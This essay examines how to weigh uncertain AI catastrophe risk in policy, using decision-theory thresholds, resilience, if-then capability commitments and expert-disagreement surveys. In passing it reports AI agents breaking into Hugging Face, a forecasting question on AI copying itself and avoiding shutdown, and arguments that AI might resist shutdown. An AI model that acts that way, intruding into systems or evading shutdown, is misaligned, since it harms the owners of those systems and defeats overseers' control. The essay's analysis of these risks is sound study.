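In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised arguments about nanotechnology and human enhancement that make weak forecasts look stronger than they are. Such an argument starts with a technology that might be possible and moves to a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, people treat the mere possibility as inevitable.

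One of Nordmann's examples is that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this. But it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts immortality research today is complicit in murder, however remote its success may be. The same thing happens when "AGI might escape human control if someone built it" becomes "AGI is going to escape human control, so we must act". Nordmann thinks people should first ask whether present conditions make the "if" likely. For example, when people are warned that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues, they ask whether it will continue and whether they can stop it.

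He also calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint about AI in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He thought alarm about superintelligence distracted people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that understand almost nothing. Each step towards that makes sense by itself. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human risks a malpractice suit, so doctors will defer to it and may in time lose the skill to do without it.

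The danger Dennett describes, that people will give authority to clueless machines, could arise without a breakthrough, which is a good reason to work on it. But concern about clueless machines and concern about dangerously capable ones don't always compete for attention. For instance, testing whether a system is competent before giving it authority guards against the first danger and may also reveal the second.

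### A threshold for acting

Decision theory can meet Nordmann's first complaint by keeping the "if" in the calculation as a probability. Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a precaution that costs c would avert a fraction e of it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss plus the cost is c + p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worthwhile when the second total is smaller, which means that

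p > c/(eL).

If c is $1 billion, L is $10,000 billion and e is 1%, the threshold for p is 1/(0.01 × 10,000), or 1%. If all credible estimates of p lie between 2% and 20%, the precaution has an expected net gain of $1 billion to $19 billion, so people who disagree about p can still agree to pay for it, even though the estimate is poor.

If the estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, the result lies between a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 19. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger here, because the average of the two estimates depends on how much weight each gets. If the 20% figure gets a weight of 5%, the average is about 1.1% and the precaution is worth taking. If it gets 4%, the average is 0.9%, which is too low to justify the precaution. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between those weights. But anyone who rejects the precaution has to be more than 95% sure that the low figure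 is right, and the sceptics' case against forecasting gives no basis for that much confidence.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when estimates differ by several factors of ten, because a few alarming scenarios can dominate them. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. The average is still the right number for a single choice that aims to minimise expected loss. The spread of estimates matters more if people can learn something before they have to commit.

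*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes giving two numbers instead of one. If a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6 for rolling a star, which CSET calls Belief, and allows a probability of up to 4/6, which it calls Plausibility. The precaution is worthwhile if Belief is above the threshold and not worthwhile if Plausibility is below it. When the threshold lies between them, the evidence leaves the decision open, which a single average would hide.

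The formula also contains two other quantities that may be as uncertain as p. With c still at 1, the threshold changes as follows.

| Fraction averted (e) | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the precaution averts 0.1% of the loss instead of 1%, the threshold rises to 10%, and an estimate of 2% to 20% no longer settles whether to act. A tenfold error in e, the fraction of the loss averted, therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in p, the probability of catastrophe. Littman's objection to early work on safety mechanisms is in effect that e is close to zero. A policy might even make catastrophe more likely, in which case e is negative and no value of p can justify the policy.

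The cost c should include whatever the same people and money would otherwise have achieved, so that it accounts for the scarcity of attention. If researchers on a precaution could have done other work worth 3, then c is 3 and the threshold is 3%. Expensive policies also have higher thresholds. A ban that costs 1,000 and averts half the loss is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. Someone whose estimate is 2% to 20% should therefore support the first precaution and oppose the ban. A commenter on Marcus's blog recommends working out such thresholds before estimating any probability, because the probability matters only for particular decisions.

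### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If L has no upper limit, the formula will justify almost anything. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. Raising L to 10^15 while keeping the other values the same lowers the threshold to one in ten trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

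One solution is to cap L. With a cap of a million, the threshold in the example can't fall below 0.01%, but the choice of cap is a moral one that people will dispute. Tiny probabilities also tend to come in opposing pairs. A god might punish belief instead of rewarding it, and a precaution has some tiny chance of causing the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, so when p is one in a trillion, nobody can tell whether e is positive.

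Most estimates of AI risk are not that small, and governments act on chances lower than even 0.1%, or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the risk of severe damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can do the same for AI. The main difficulty with AI risk is therefore the poor evidence for p, and the wager is a problem only for those who rely on an enormous L to make up for that poor evidence.

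### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's own answer is to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They list early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and support for a free press. Suppose such a policy brings other benefits worth b. The threshold then becomes

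p > (c − b)/(eL),

which is zero or less once b is at least as large as c. People who think AI poses no existential risk can support a policy like this for its other benefits.

They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. In their view, nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure, as when worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. They argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions would gain little time, since freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay experts to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals and power grids. But they concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that a short delay could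 help defenders prepare, and that American governments have done little to build resilience.

Some of their proposals still depend on a probability. They also favour releasing models openly and encouraging competition, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing this cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that follows the advice is assuming that superintelligence is unlikely or at least some way off. Resilience also works best against harms that leave most of society intact. Still, many of the measures appeal to people who reject the essay's outlook. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, which makes it more urgent to keep improving defences.

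LawAI, a research organisation, argues for "optionality", which means building governments' capacity to respond to many possible futures. This doesn't require predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but LawAI does assume a real possibility that it will arrive within ten years. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay has its own risks.

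### Commitments that need no date

A government or company can also make an if-then commitment, promising in advance specific safeguards, or a halt, if tests find a specific capability. Unlike the arguments that Nordmann criticised, the commitment remains conditional, because the safeguards or halt begin only once a test has found the capability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law of this kind in June 2026. Public TV reported that it would require independent testing of models above a certain level of computing power and let the government block the release of any that failed.

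OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary example. The version published in 2025 ties safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, so nobody had to predict when a model would reach them. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

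Such commitments still assume that tests can find the capability. A trigger set at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have fired for Astra with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. Results can also be unclear. In August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model where stronger controls were not met. A commitment needs a rule for unclear results, because otherwise a developer can wait for certainty while the model improves.

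They assume enough warning too. Suppose testers run their tests every m months, safeguards take s months to prepare, and the capability doubles every D months. To leave enough time, the trigger must be below the dangerous level by a factor of at least

2^((m + s)/D).

With tests every three months and six months of preparation, nine months could pass between one test and the end of preparations prompted by the next. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 4.8 over those nine months. If it doubles every two months, the factor is 23. A commitment that sets no date therefore still depends on a forecast of how fast capability will grow, and a sudden jump in capability could defeat it.

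Harm can also occur before the trigger is met. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks before OpenAI declared any model Critical. A government could use incidents like this as triggers instead, but it would have to hear about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European Union's reporting duty has important gaps. It cites two other incidents, from May and June 2026, that became known only later.

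### Why informed people still disagree

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested whether more discussion would narrow the range of estimates. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and people in the effective altruism community, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

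The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

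Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted long theoretical arguments. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The study describes how two particular groups reasoned, but it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common their views are.

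The disagreement matters less for some policies than for others. One sceptic thought governments had no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. This is the threshold argument, and it holds for precautions with a threshold below 1%. But a 25% chance would justify the ban with a threshold of 20%, while a 1% chance would not.

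For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 experts took part, two-thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. While 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

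One cluster of respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, and the other saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is central to the argument that AI might resist shutdown. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research.

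That may be true of some people, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. One passage doesn't provide much information, but the result doesn't suggest that explaining the arguments would bring the two sides much closer.
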